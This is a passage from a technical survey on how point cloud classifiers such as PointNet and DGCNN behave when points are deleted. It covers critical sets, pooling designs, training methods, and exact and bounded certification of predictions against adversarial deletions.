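Robustness to shifted points does not carry over to deletion. Alonso and colleagues' training method adds information about local curvature and rewards stable predictions under small rotations and noise. It improved accuracy on ModelNet40 by an average of 20 percentage points across eight attacks, but under deletion four of the five networks scored slightly lower than with ordinary training. Outlier removal again lowered accuracy under attack, from 89.2% to 84.3% for the ordinary DGCNN.

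### Attacked clouds that also mislead people

A changed prediction is a mistake only if the remaining points still show the original object. Zheng and colleagues report that people also took several of their attacked clouds for other objects. In one example, deleting 5% of a bench's points changed the network's prediction and could also mislead a human viewer. If an attack removes the base of a lamp and the rest looks like a different object, the new prediction may be reasonable. When it is, the drop in accuracy overstates how badly the network is failing.

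The objection is somewhat convincing at 200 deletions, which remove a fifth of the cloud, usually from one place. But it is based on a few pictures rather than a test in which people labelled a representative sample of attacked clouds, so it is unclear how many of the errors it applies to.

Naderi and colleagues' transfer results suggest that for most of PointNet's errors at 100 deletions, the remaining points still contained enough information to identify the object. PointNet misclassified 40.0% of the clouds attacked with its own saliency scores, while PointConv misclassified only 15.6% of the same clouds. PointNet was therefore wrong and PointConv right on at least 24% of all the test clouds, which is more than half of PointNet's errors.

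The objection is even weaker for very small deletions. Zhang and colleagues judge their attacked clouds to be visually indistinguishable from the originals, including those missing 40 of 1,024 points, yet deleting those 40 points reduced PointNet's accuracy by ten percentage points. The point cloud of a man that PointNet classified as a plant had lost only 32 of its 2,048 points.

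## Which networks keep the property

Theorem 2 covers plain PointNet, but most of the networks in the attack experiments have a different design. For the proof to work, a network has to meet three conditions:

1. It computes each point's features from that point alone.
2. It combines the points in one step, by taking the maximum of each feature.
3. It computes nothing else from the whole cloud.

Zheng and colleagues likewise limit the theory to networks of this form. But a network that breaks one of the conditions may still have points that one can delete without changing the output at all. Leaving ties aside, the same kind of argument shows which points are enough to keep:

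| Network | Difference from plain PointNet | Enough to keep for an identical output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PointNet | none | the critical set |
| Full PointNet | two more max poolings, in the alignment networks | three critical sets |
| PointNet++ | features of neighbourhoods around chosen centres | all the centres and every point that supplies a local maximum |
| DGCNN | features of nearest neighbours | the final critical set and all the neighbours of every remaining point |
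| Average or attention pooling | every point has some weight | in general, the whole cloud |

### Three critical sets in the full PointNet

Each alignment network in Qi and colleagues' design is a small PointNet with its own max pooling over 1,024 features. The first one reads the raw coordinates and outputs a 3 × 3 matrix that transforms them. If a smaller cloud T still contains this network's critical set C₁, the matrix is the same, so every remaining point gets the same new coordinates.

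The second alignment network therefore receives the same 64 features as before for each remaining point. If T also contains its critical set C₂, the 64 × 64 matrix doesn't change either. The final pooling then works on unchanged features, and T only has to contain the final critical set C₃. The output is identical for every T with

C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ C₃ ⊆ T ⊆ S.

Each of the three sets has at most K points, so the bound rises from K to 3K, or 3,072 points. The bound guarantees redundant points only in clouds larger than that, so it doesn't guarantee any in the standard cloud of 1,024 points.

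In practice the sets are smaller and may overlap. *Why Discard if You can Recycle?* (Chen, Kakillioglu and colleagues, 2022) found that an average of 335.8 out of 1,024 points supply a maximum in PointNet's final pooling. If all three sets were this size and were chosen independently at random, their union would contain about 713 points, leaving about 311 that are safe to delete. The real number of safe deletions is probably higher, because the three poolings are likely to favour some of the same corners and tips.

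Deleting a point of C₁ can change the first alignment matrix, which moves every other point. A feature may then rise as well as fall, so the range from 0 to u_j(S) no longer bounds it. Leaving out both alignment networks avoids this but lowers accuracy on intact clouds by 2.1 percentage points. With only the first one, Qi and colleagues' network scored 87.9%, 0.8 points more than with neither, but this version has two critical sets to keep.

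### Centring and scaling after a deletion

Software usually centres a cloud and scales it to fit inside the unit sphere before classifying it. In experiments on ModelNet40, this normally happens before points are deleted. With a real sensor, the points go missing first and the software normalises the remaining ones.

If the classifier centres the cloud on the mean of its points, deleting one point at distance 1 from the centre of a 1,024-point cloud moves the mean by 1/1,023, or about 0.001. All the other points shift by that amount, so nearly every feature changes slightly and the theorem no longer applies. The shift is harmless for most single deletions, but deleting a tight cluster of 200 points at distance 1 moves the mean by about 0.24. If the classifier also rescales the cloud, deleting an isolated tip makes the rest of the object larger.

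Centring each point cloud on the midpoint of its bounding box would restore the exact property. The midpoint depends on at most six points, those with the smallest and largest x, y and z. The scale depends on one more, the point furthest from the midpoint. If these points and the critical set remain, plain PointNet's output does not change, so at most K + 7 points determine it.

Padding a reduced cloud with copies of a remaining point is harmless, unlike padding it with zeros. Drawing a new random sample of fixed size from a larger scan is not harmless, because the sample may omit critical points that were not deleted.

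### Centres and neighbours

PointNet++, as Kamal and colleagues describe it, chooses centres by farthest point sampling, groups the points within a fixed radius of each centre and applies a small PointNet to each group. Deleting a point can change the centres only if that point is itself a centre, even though the sampling compares all the points each time it chooses a centre.

PointNet++ chooses each new centre by taking the point farthest from its nearest existing centre. If the points lie on a line at 0, 8, 11, 14 and 20, and the first of three centres is 0, the second is 20 and the third is 11, which is 9 away from its nearest centre. Deleting 8 or 14 leaves these centres unchanged. Deleting 20 makes 14 the second centre and 8 the third, so 11 is no longer a centre even though it is still in the cloud. PointNet++ measures the coordinates in a group from its centre, so changing the centres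 changes the features even for points that stay where they were.

The output does not change as long as the centres and the local maximisers remain. This weaker version of the property may allow few points to be deleted safely. A common setting uses 512 centres, which is half of a 1,024-point cloud even before counting the local maximisers. Many implementations also cap the number of points in a group, so deleting one point can admit another that the cap had excluded, which can change the output.

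DGCNN replaces deleted neighbours by design, because it computes a point's features from its k nearest neighbours. Each layer searches for neighbours again using the features from the layer before. Suppose k = 2, and a point's two nearest neighbours contribute 5 and 3 to some feature, so the maximum is 5. The third-nearest neighbour would contribute 8. Deleting the neighbour that contributes 3 brings in the third one and raises the maximum to 8. Deleting a point in DGCNN can therefore have the same effect as inserting one in PointNet.

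Each point is, on average, a neighbour of k others, and k is often 20, so deleting one point also alters about 20 neighbourhoods in the first layer. These changes then spread to more points in the next layer.

The number of points that supply a maximum in DGCNN's final pooling can be a misleading guide to how many points are safe to delete. Chen and colleagues found an average of 456.5 out of 1,024. The remaining 567 or so are not safe to delete, because the network has already used their coordinates to compute their neighbours' features.

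### Transformers

Point cloud transformers combine several of these complications. *PointLoRA* (2025) describes the standard way to prepare their input. The network picks centres by farthest point sampling, takes the k nearest points around each centre as a patch, subtracts the centre's coordinates, and uses a small PointNet to turn each patch into a feature vector called a token. Attention layers then replace each token with a weighted sum over all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax and are always positive, so a change in one patch reaches every token.

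*Enhancing point cloud analysis via neighbor aggregation correction* (2025) notes that other transformers apply attention to a point's neighbours, again with softmax weights. *Point Transformer V2* (2022) replaces the sampled centres with a grid and merges the points in each cell. If the grid stays fixed, deleting a point doesn't move any other point to a different cell. This step therefore avoids the chain of changes in farthest point sampling, but the attention layers still depend on the deleted point.

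*How Many Tokens Do 3D Point Cloud Transformer Architectures Really Need?* (2025) found that point cloud transformers work with far fewer tokens during attention. The method merges similar tokens, so each merged token retains information from all of them, whereas deleting points removes their information before the network processes the input. The result therefore doesn't show that these networks are robust to missing points.

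### Small changes instead of none

With attention pooling, the global feature is g = Σ a_i f_i, where f_i is the feature vector of point i and the positive weights a_i add up to 1. Suppose an adversary deletes a set of points with total weight A and weighted average feature f_D. If each point's attention score depends only on that point, the other weights grow in proportion, and the new global feature g′ satisfies

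g′ − g = A (g′ − f_D).

So no feature can change by more than A times its spread, the difference between its highest and lowest values in the cloud. With average pooling, A is k/n, so deleting ten of 1,024 points changes each feature by less than 1% of its spread, whichever ten the adversary picks. With max pooling, deleting one point can lower a feature by its whole spread.

Exact invariance covers only deletions that spare the critical set, and an attacker has no reason to choose those. Pooling that changes only slightly under any deletion may be more useful. Robustness also depends on the classifier head, because the averages of two classes may differ so little that even a small change crosses the decision boundary. With attention pooling, the bound on this change is weak if the weight is concentrated on a few points. If one point has half the weight, deleting it can change a feature by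 up to half its spread across the points.

The experiments also show that a network can tolerate deleted points without being invariant to their deletion. In Zheng and colleagues' attack, PointNet++ and DGCNN kept more accuracy than PointNet, which fits the theorem most closely. Dang and colleagues' network adjusts its features using a signal computed from the whole cloud, which breaks the third condition outright, but it classified most clouds correctly from only 128 random points.

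*Point-LN* adds the mean to the maximum, both within neighbourhoods and over the whole cloud. The mean breaks the exact invariance, and the maximum can still fall as far as it would with max pooling alone.

### Sorting instead of taking the maximum

Sun and colleagues argue that max pooling is a poor fit for adversarial training. For each feature, the gradient reaches only the point with the largest value, so the other 1,023 points contribute nothing to what the network learns about that feature. They tested two kinds of trainable replacement. Attention pooling gives each point one weight for all its features. Sorting-based pooling sorts each feature's values from highest to lowest and learns how to combine them.

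Their own method, DeepSym, sorts each feature and passes the sorted list through a five-layer network that all the features share. FSPool takes a weighted sum of the list instead. SoftPool sorts the points by one feature at a time, keeps the top few and applies a convolutional network to them. All the networks in this comparison are PointNets that learned from attacked examples:

| Pooling | Accuracy on clean clouds | Accuracy under attack |
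|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Attention (ATT) | 73.5% | 22.1% |
| Multi-head attention (PMA) | 73.9% | 25.4% |
| FSPool | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| SoftPool | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSym | 82.7% | 33.6% |

With a stronger attack during training, DeepSym reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 18.5% for max pooling. DeepSym increased the running time from 2.21 to 3.10 milliseconds and the number of parameters from 0.8 to 1.4 million.

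The attacks in these tests shift points, so the figures don't measure resistance to deletion. There is reason to expect sorting to help somewhat with deletion, since a sorted list includes the substitutes that max pooling ignores. In the five-point example, the sorted values of the first feature are 9, 8, 3, 2 and 1, and the head could learn to rely on several of them. However, deleting b, which had no effect under max pooling, changes the list to 9, 3, 2 and 1.

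DeepSym also has to stretch the shorter list back to its usual length by interpolation, so almost any deletion changes its output a little. SoftPool is an exception because it uses only the top m points for each feature, and its output stays identical if all of those remain. These points form a critical set with up to m points per feature, instead of the one per feature in max pooling.

### Training on the discarded points

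Chen and colleagues keep max pooling but change the training. Their method pools once to get the usual global feature F₁, sets aside the points that supplied it, and pools the rest to get a second global feature, F₂. Repeating the step gives F₃. Before changing any training, they classified test clouds from each feature alone:

| Network | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 90.1% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
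| PointNet++ | 93.1% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| DGCNN | 92.5% | 92.2% | 92.0% |

For plain PointNet, F₂ is exactly what the network would compute with the critical set deleted, and F₃ is what it would compute with the next critical set deleted too. The PointNet row is therefore consistent with Dovrat and colleagues' finding that the network can do without its critical set, and extends that finding to a second round of deletion. The networks in the other two rows computed their pooled features with every point present, so those rows do not test deletion.

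The method, called recycling max pooling, then trains the network to classify correctly from F₂ as well as F₁. An extra loss term keeps the error from F₁ slightly below the error from F₂. Accuracy on ModelNet40 rose by 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on the network. On ScanObjectNN, which consists of real scans, PointNet improved from 79.4% to 80.6% and DGCNN from 83.1% to 87.1%. *ToThePoint* (2023) later applied recycling to contrastive pre-training, in which a network learns from unlabelled clouds by comparing their features.

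Recycling happens only during training, so a plain PointNet trained this way still satisfies Theorem 2. Training also exposes the network to one severe deletion per cloud. It is less clear whether this helps against an attacker, because an attack usually removes only some of the critical points, along with their substitutes. The resulting global feature mixes original maxima with much lower values, unlike either F₁ or F₂. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test resistance to deliberately chosen deletions.

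They also suggest that networks using a larger share of their points are more accurate. PointNet uses 33%, DGCNN 45% and PointNet++ 72%, and accuracy rises in the same order. But PointNet++ pools only 256 centres, so its 72% is 184 centres, the fewest of the three. *DG-MVP* (2025) reports a similar correlation for networks that have to generalise across datasets. There, PointNet++ uses 95 points, DGCNN 151 and GDANet, the most accurate, 221. Each comparison has only three networks, which differ in many other ways. *DG-MVP* itself classifies several views of the cloud instead of using a point-based network.

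### Spreading attention over the object

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *CAP*, replace max pooling with attention to stop a classifier from depending on a few small parts of an object. The network learns one query vector ω_c for each class c, and gives point i the weight

α_{i,c} = exp(h_i · ω_c / τ) / Σ_{c′} exp(h_i · ω_{c′} / τ).

It then sums the weighted features of all the sampled points. A higher temperature τ makes the weights more even, and random sampling keeps the network from relying on the same points every time. Each point's weights add up to 1 over the classes, not over the points, so deleting a point after sampling removes its term from the sum without changing the other weights. This is closer to sum pooling than to averaging. A second part of the method trains the network to keep the features of different classes far apart.

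On ModelNet40, CAP lowered the average success rate of nine attacks on PointNet from 70.2% to 2.7%, while accuracy on clean clouds rose from 86.2% to 86.8%. All nine attacks add or shift points. An attack counts as successful only if the network predicts the wrong class the attacker chose in advance, so the other predictions were not necessarily correct. The figures are for the whole method and don't show how much the pooling contributed.

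Ding and colleagues also offer what they call a robustness certification, and this part does include deletions. They apply random perturbations, record how far the features move and use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate the largest possible movement. The result is an estimate rather than a proof, and the most harmful deletion may be far more unusual than anything in the random sample.

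### Training against shifted points

A direct test of deletion comes from Alonso and colleagues, who compared several ways of training the same five networks. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses shifted points and no deletions, helped slightly when they deleted the 100 most salient of 2,048 points:

| Training | Average accuracy after deletion, ModelNet40 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% |
| Adversarial, with shifted points | 89.9% |
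| Local geometric features only | 89.1% |
| Consistency loss only | 89.7% |
| Geometric features and consistency loss | 88.6% |

The method's consistency loss rewards stable predictions. The full method, in the last row, performed worst here despite its large gains against shifted points. Its geometric features come from a graph of neighbouring points, so even a PointNet that uses them no longer processes each point alone, and deleting a point changes the inputs for nearby points. This may contribute to the weak result, but the features did not worsen performance when used without the consistency loss.

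None of these differences is large. Each network's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, and adversarial training also raised average accuracy on intact clouds by 0.4 points. The attack lowered the ordinary networks' accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, which leaves little room for any training method to improve on them. A much better test would repeat the comparison with more deletions and recompute the saliency scores after every few.

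## Guarantees against any k deleted points

Theorem 2 already provides one kind of deletion certificate without extra computation. A single pass through plain PointNet finds the critical set, and deleting any set of points outside it leaves the classification unchanged, even when 595 points are removed at once from an average ModelNet40 cloud.

However, this certificate applies only when every critical point remains. An adversary who can delete even one point can choose a critical one, and the theorem doesn't bound how far the margin then falls, so it gives no guarantee even for k = 1. A smaller class-sufficient set would make more deletions safe, but an adversary could still delete a point from that set. The certificate is more useful when whoever deletes the points wants to preserve the output, for example when thinning a cloud to save computation.

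Ties are an exception. If at least k + 1 points attain each feature's maximum, deleting any k points cannot lower any entry of u(S). Giving the network k + 1 copies of every point would force such ties, but this only helps against an adversary who has to delete the copies one by one. It doesn't protect against points lost in the sensor, because the software can only copy the points that remain.

### One deletion, and an exact search for more

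For k = 1, the exact answer is easy to find because only the critical points need testing. The test for each critical point replaces the maxima that point supplied with the second-highest values, runs the head and computes the margin. If every margin is positive, no single deletion changes the class. This holds in the five-point example, where the lowest margin is 0.5. An average cloud needs 429 runs of the head, which would take less than half a second even at the speed Qi and colleagues reported for the whole network.

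Each test also covers some larger deletions. Once c is gone, the critical set is {a, d}, so deleting b and e as well still leaves a margin of 0.5. An exact search for larger k can therefore delete one critical point, compute the critical set of the remaining cloud, and repeat until k points are gone, trying every critical point at each step.

The search can't miss a harmful set D. If D contains no point of the current critical set, deleting D has no effect. If D does contain one, some branch of the search deletes that point, and the same argument applies to the rest of D.

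The search examines fewer cases than checking every possible set of deletions, but still too many when k is large. If the critical set stays near 429 points, the search examines at most about 184,000 cases for k = 2, compared with 524,000 possible pairs. For k = 10, it would have to examine more than 5 × 10¹⁹ different sets.

### Bounding each feature separately

A certificate for larger k has to cover many deletions with one calculation. Let v_{j,r} be the r-th largest value of feature j over the cloud, so that v_{j,1} = u_j(S). An adversary who deletes k points cannot delete all of the top k + 1 points for a feature, so at least one of them remains. For every set D of at most k points,

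v_{j,k+1} ≤ u_j(S \ D) ≤ v_{j,1}.

This is an order-statistic bound (an order statistic is the r-th largest value in a list). It is tighter than the range [0, u_j(S)], which holds for deletions of any size. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) proves a more general version for networks that take a maximum over neighbouring nodes in a graph, and shows that the bound is tight for each feature on its own. Here, deleting the k points with the highest values of feature j lowers that feature's maximum to exactly v_{j,k+1}.

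The next step is to pass these ranges through the head. Suppose each input j of a layer lies between l_j and t_j. The smallest possible value of output i, before the ReLU, is

b_i + Σ_{W_ij > 0} W_ij · l_j + Σ_{W_ij < 0} W_ij · t_j,

where W_ij are the layer's weights and b_i is its constant term. Swapping l_j and t_j gives the largest possible value. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range.

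Let z_y be the score of the predicted class and z_c the score of another class. At the last layer, bounding the difference z_y − z_c directly gives a tighter result than bounding the two scores separately, because the contributions of features that raise both scores partly cancel. If the lower bound is positive for all 39 other classes, no deletion of up to k points changes the prediction. Sorting each feature's values once gives the ranges for every k, so one can raise k until the certificate fails.

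### Why the bound is loose

In the five-point example with k = 1, the first feature lies between 8 and 9, the second between 3 and 7, and the third between 5 and 6. The lowest margin within these ranges is 8 + 3 − 6 − 5.5 = −0.5, but the true worst margin is 0.5, reached by deleting c. The bound is sound because it never exceeds the true worst margin, but here it fails to certify a prediction that no single deletion can change.

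This result uses the vector (8, 3, 6), which is left after deleting both a and c. The bound treats each feature separately, so it allows a single deletion to lower every feature at once.

In a full-sized PointNet the same problem is much worse. For k = 1, the bound lets all 1,024 features fall to their second-highest values, whereas deleting an average critical point lowers only 2.4 of them. The bound also assumes the most harmful combination, in which features that support the predicted class fall and those that count against it stay at their maximum. Dovrat and colleagues found that PointNet hardly needs its critical set, but this is little reassurance here because deleting the whole set lowers both kinds of feature.

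Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, describe the same weakness in graph networks. For networks that sum or average features, they reduce it by applying the next layer's weights to each neighbour's features before combining them, so that each neighbour contributes either all of its features or none. This doesn't work for a maximum, because applying the weights first can change the result. In the five-point example, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ is at most 9 for any single point, but u₁ + u₂ − u₃ is 10.

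A different way to tighten the bound is to track which points have to go before a feature can fall. Suppose the margin is a linear function of u(S), with weight w_j on feature j. The feature falls from its r-th largest value to the next only if the adversary deletes all r of its top points. Charge each of those r points an equal share of the damage,

w_j (v_{j,r} − v_{j,r+1}) / r,

for every feature with a positive weight and every r up to k. If the adversary deletes all r points, the shares add up to the actual damage. If the adversary deletes only some of them, the shares overstate it. The k largest totals therefore add up to at least the damage that any k deletions can do.

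With k = 1 in the example, a has a charge of 1, c has a charge of 4 and the other points have none. Subtracting 4 from the original margin of 4.5 gives the exact answer. With k = 2 the charges are 3.5 for a, 2.5 for b, 4.5 for c and 0.5 for d:

| Deletions allowed | True lowest margin | Order-statistic bound | Bound from charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −6.5 | −3.5 |

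A real head isn't linear, but some verifiers compute a linear lower bound on the margin that holds within the given ranges, and the charges could use the weights of that bound. It is unclear how tight the result would be for a trained PointNet.

### The exact worst case is hard to compute

No algorithm is likely to find the exact worst case quickly for every network. To see why, suppose each feature equals 1 at exactly two points and 0 everywhere else, so that it can be drawn as a line joining those two points. A feature falls to 0 only if the adversary deletes both of its points. If the margin is the number of features that still equal 1, minus a constant, the worst deletion is the set of k points with the most lines among them.

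Finding that set is the densest-k-subgraph problem. It is at least as hard as the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k dots that are all joined to one another, because k dots are all joined exactly when there are k(k − 1)/2 lines among them. The clique problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

A small example shows why the problem is difficult. Take four points p, q, r and s, joined by lines pq, pr, qr and rs, where each line is a feature that is lost only when both its endpoints are deleted. Let the margin be the number of remaining features minus 1.5, so the full cloud has a margin of 2.5. Deleting any one point leaves the margin unchanged, and deleting two removes at most one feature. But deleting p, q and r removes three features and lowers the margin to −0.5, while deleting any other three points leaves it positive. A greedy attack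 has no basis for choosing its first point, because all four single deletions give the same margin.

The head in this construction only counts, so the difficulty comes entirely from points that can substitute for one another. Lu and colleagues prove hardness for maximum aggregation with a construction in which no point has a substitute. Each deletable neighbour supplies its own feature, whose value is a whole number. The later layers add up the remaining values, and the class changes only if the total equals a target. An attacker therefore has to solve the subset-sum problem, which is also NP-complete. Checking a proposed attack is easy, but proving that none exists is coNP-complete.

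In both constructions, the number of features grows with the number of points. Neither construction proves that a particular trained PointNet with 1,024 features is hard to certify, and exact solvers often succeed on practical cases of problems that are hard in general.

### Is Iterative Salience Occlusion a verifier?

Wicker and Kwiatkowska call their attack a verification algorithm, meaning that it finds the smallest harmful deletion or guarantees that there is none. Their proof assumes an exhaustive search that tries every order of deleting the critical points. In their experiments, they stopped the search after a few seconds per object, long before it could have tried every order.

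Running the algorithm to completion is infeasible because a critical set of 475 points has more than 10¹⁰⁶⁶ possible orders. Trying every subset of the whole 2,048-point cloud would be faster, since there are only about 10⁶¹⁶ of them.

Even with unlimited time, the published algorithm can miss an attack, because it refuses any deletion that raises the network's confidence in the correct class. Take a cloud of three points and a network with two classes, where the margin is u₁ − u₂ − u₃:

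| Point | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| y | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The full cloud has a margin of 4. Deleting x alone raises it to 5 and deleting y alone raises it to 6, but deleting both lowers it to −2 and changes the class. With two classes, confidence rises and falls with the margin, so the algorithm deletes neither x nor y. It doesn't try z either, because z isn't critical. It therefore misses the two-point attack.

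Ties can also make the algorithm fail. In the four-point example with p, q, r and s, no point is critical under Wicker and Kwiatkowska's single-removal definition, so the algorithm would delete nothing, even though deleting p, q and r changes the class.

One can repair the method by using Qi and colleagues' definition of the critical set, recomputing the set after every deletion, and trying every choice, including those that raise confidence. The repaired method is the exact search described above, which takes far too long for ten deletions.

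### Exact verifiers for graph networks

The closest working tools come from research on graph neural networks. These networks give each node a list of features, and each layer updates the list by combining the features of neighbouring nodes with a sum, an average or a maximum. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska's verifier, GNNev, determines exactly whether deleting up to a given number of edges can change a prediction.

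Plain PointNet has the same form when drawn as a star. Each point is an outer node with features h(x), connected by an edge to a single central node. The central node takes the maximum over its neighbours, and the later layers serve as the head. Deleting an edge has the same effect on the output as deleting its point, so the limit on deleted edges becomes the limit k on deleted points. GNNev represents a deleted edge by setting its contribution to zero, which does not change the maximum over the remaining points because PointNet's features are never negative.

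GNNev turns the question into constraints for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. Each deletable edge gets a yes-or-no variable. The constraints limit the number of deletions, describe the network's layers, and require another class to score at least as high as the predicted one. If no assignment satisfies all the constraints, the prediction is robust.

To save time, GNNev starts with only the last layer and the ranges from the order-statistic bound, and adds earlier layers only if this simplified problem has a solution. For a PointNet represented as a star graph, it would try to prove robustness from the head alone before considering individual deletions.

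RobLight, the tool by Lu and colleagues, uses its own search instead of a general solver. At each step it checks whether the current graph is misclassified, then whether simple bounds prove robustness. If neither check is conclusive, it picks an undecided edge and considers keeping and deleting it as separate cases.

In the five-point example with k = 1, the order-statistic bound alone is loose, giving −0.5, so the proof splits on whether the adversary deletes c. If the adversary deletes c, no deletions are left and the margin is exactly 0.5. If c stays, the second feature stays at 7, and the lowest possible margin is 8 + 7 − 6 − 5.5 = 3.5. Both margins are positive, so one split is enough for a certificate.

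In GNNev's own tests on three-layer networks, maximum aggregation became noticeably slower when the budget reached five edges. Liu and colleagues suspect that Gurobi handles the maximum constraints inefficiently. Lu and colleagues then compared the two tools on four-layer networks, with a limit of 300 seconds per case. They used Cora and CiteSeer, two networks of scientific papers linked by citations. For maximum aggregation, the numbers of papers for which each tool reached an answer were:

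| Edge deletions allowed | GNNev, Cora (of 2,708) | RobLight, Cora | GNNev, CiteSeer (of 3,312) | RobLight, CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,177 | 2,708 | 3,042 | 3,312 |
| 2 | 1,564 | 2,708 | 2,705 | 3,312 |
| 5 | 1,645 | 2,708 | 2,621 | 3,303 |
| 10 | 1,706 | 2,689 | 2,652 | 3,279 |

RobLight solved nearly every case even at a budget of ten, so the slowdown comes from GNNev's approach rather than from the maximum itself. However, GNNev has the advantage of using a general solver. Unlike RobLight, such solvers can produce a record of the proof for others to check.

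These results are much less encouraging for point clouds than for citation graphs. Papers have an average of two incoming edges in Cora and 1.4 in CiteSeer, so a budget of ten deletions may cover most of the edges that could matter. A standard point cloud would have 1,024 deletable edges leading to a single node. Liu and colleagues warn that the computation GNNev needs grows quickly with the number of deletable edges, and in the worst case RobLight has to try every permitted deletion.

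RobLight would also lose one of its most effective shortcuts, deciding the edges nearest the target node first, because all edges in a star are equally near. The budget-aware version of the bound hardly affected RobLight's running time on citation graphs, but it would probably matter far more on a star. Without it, the lower end of every feature's range would be zero until the search had marked some points as kept.

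The network's width is another obstacle. Lu and colleagues know of no exact results for graph networks with more than four layers or more than 32 features per hidden layer, whereas PointNet pools 1,024 features. A PointNet narrowed to 64 features seems a more realistic first target, though it would lose a few percentage points of accuracy.

A large number of points is less of a problem. After at most k deletions, only points that were originally among the top k + 1 for at least one feature can supply a maximum, so a verifier can ignore the rest. With k = 5 and 1,024 features, this reduces a scan of 100,000 points to at most 6,144. For the standard cloud of 1,024 points, a reduction is not guaranteed.

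Liu and colleagues also found that networks with average aggregation were less robust to deleted edges than those with maximum or sum aggregation on several datasets, including Cora and CiteSeer. An average over two neighbours can change greatly when one of them is removed, even though average pooling over the many points of a point cloud is guaranteed to change only slightly.

### Verifiers for moved points

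Existing verifiers for PointNet cover points that move, not points that are deleted. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* introduces 3DCertify, which proves that the predicted class stays the same under every rotation, twist or other smooth deformation in a given range. For rotations of up to 60 degrees in either direction about the vertical axis, it certified 95.7% of the 64-point clouds that plain PointNet classified correctly. 3DCertify relies on bounds because, according to the paper, point cloud models are too complex for exact verification.

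Moved and deleted points pose different difficulties. When points move, every point is still present, but its features are uncertain. 3DCertify therefore has to bound a maximum over many uncertain values, and the bound becomes less precise as the cloud grows. For rotations of up to 3 degrees, calculated in one step, it certified 93.5% of objects with 64 points but only 37.1% with 1,024. When points are deleted from the input to plain PointNet, the features of the remaining points are known exactly, and the only uncertainty is which points remain. A bound that relies on a particular point staying in the cloud, such as 3DCertify's lower bound on the maximum, no longer holds.

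3DCertify's results do suggest how to make a deletion certificate succeed more often. In one test, each point could move independently by up to 0.01 per coordinate. The paper compared ordinary training with adversarial training and with provable training, which teaches the network to classify correctly even when the calculation uses ranges instead of exact values. For max pooling and 64 points, the results were:

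| Training | Accuracy | Correctly classified objects with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| Provable | 77.6% | 91.4% |

Provable training also worked on clouds of 2,048 points, with 77.4% accuracy and certificates for 94.9% of the correctly classified objects. So the order-statistic bound might certify very little on an ordinary PointNet and much more on one trained with the same ranges. Such training could reduce accuracy substantially, as provable training lowered it by about eight percentage points in this test. With average pooling instead of max pooling, provable training produced fewer certificates (85.3%) and lower accuracy (72.7%).

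Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) built 3DVerifier, which finds the largest point movement for which it can prove that the class stays the same. On a small PointNet with max pooling, 1,024 points and no alignment networks, the average certified movement was 0.0135 per coordinate, compared with 0.0085 for 3DCertify. The stronger of two attacks needed an average movement of 0.0345 to change the class. The true limit lies between the certified movement and the movement used by the successful attack, and the gap between them is wide even with 3DVerifier.

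3DVerifier can also handle the full PointNet, in which an alignment network multiplies the points by a matrix that depends on them. Mu and colleagues bound the product of these two uncertain quantities with linear functions. A deletion certificate for the full PointNet would need a similar step, because deleting a point can change the matrix. The features of the remaining points would then be ranges instead of exact values. The order-statistic bound would still work, with the (k + 1)-th largest lower end as the lower limit and the largest upper end as the upper limit. But the ranges would be wider, so the certificate would fail more often.

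No published verifier appears to apply these methods to points deleted from a PointNet. The certificates that cover deletion are PointGuard, by Liu and colleagues, and PointCert, by Zhang and colleagues. Both classify many small parts of the cloud and take a vote, which guarantees the winning class for a stated number of deleted points without using critical sets.

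## Guarantees from the spacing of the points

The certificates against any k deletions assume a limit on how many points an adversary removes. A certificate can instead assume that every deleted point is close to a remaining point. The pooled features then change little because h is continuous, and the guarantee can cover any number of deletions.

### Gaps and Lipschitz constants

The Hausdorff distance between two clouds is the largest distance from any point of either cloud to the nearest point of the other. When deletion turns S into T, every point of T is also in S, so the Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from a deleted point to its nearest surviving point, or the gap for short. Thinning a table evenly to half its points leaves a small gap, while deleting one whole leg leaves a large one, even if the leg has only 50 points.

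The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs.

Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*, calculated this constant for several kinds of pooling. For max pooling over K features, it is √K with respect to Hausdorff distance. Suppose the gap, measured between feature vectors h(x) instead of positions, is g. If a deleted point had the maximum value of feature j, some remaining point has a feature vector within g of the deleted point's, so the remaining point's value of feature j is at most g lower. Each entry of u(S) therefore falls by at most g, and if all K entries fall by g, u(S) moves by √K · g.

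The five-point example has no positions, but its feature vectors are enough to check the bound:

| Deleted | Gap between feature vectors | Largest fall of any feature |
|---|---|---|
| b and e | 1.7 | 0 |
| a | 1.7 | 1 |
| c | 5.1 | 4 |
| a and b | 6.8 | 6 |

The gap doesn't depend on which points are critical, so deleting b and e gets the same bound as deleting a, even though deleting b and e doesn't change the output. The gap does depend on whether the remaining points include a close substitute for each deleted one. If only a is deleted, b is a close substitute, but deleting both makes the gap four times as large.

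For a whole network, let L_h be the constant of the point function and L_head that of the head. A gap of ε in space becomes a gap of at most L_h · ε between feature vectors, so the vector of class scores moves by at most

√K · L_head · L_h · ε.

The network's true constant may be smaller, because the three worst cases need not occur together.

### Why earth mover's distance does not work

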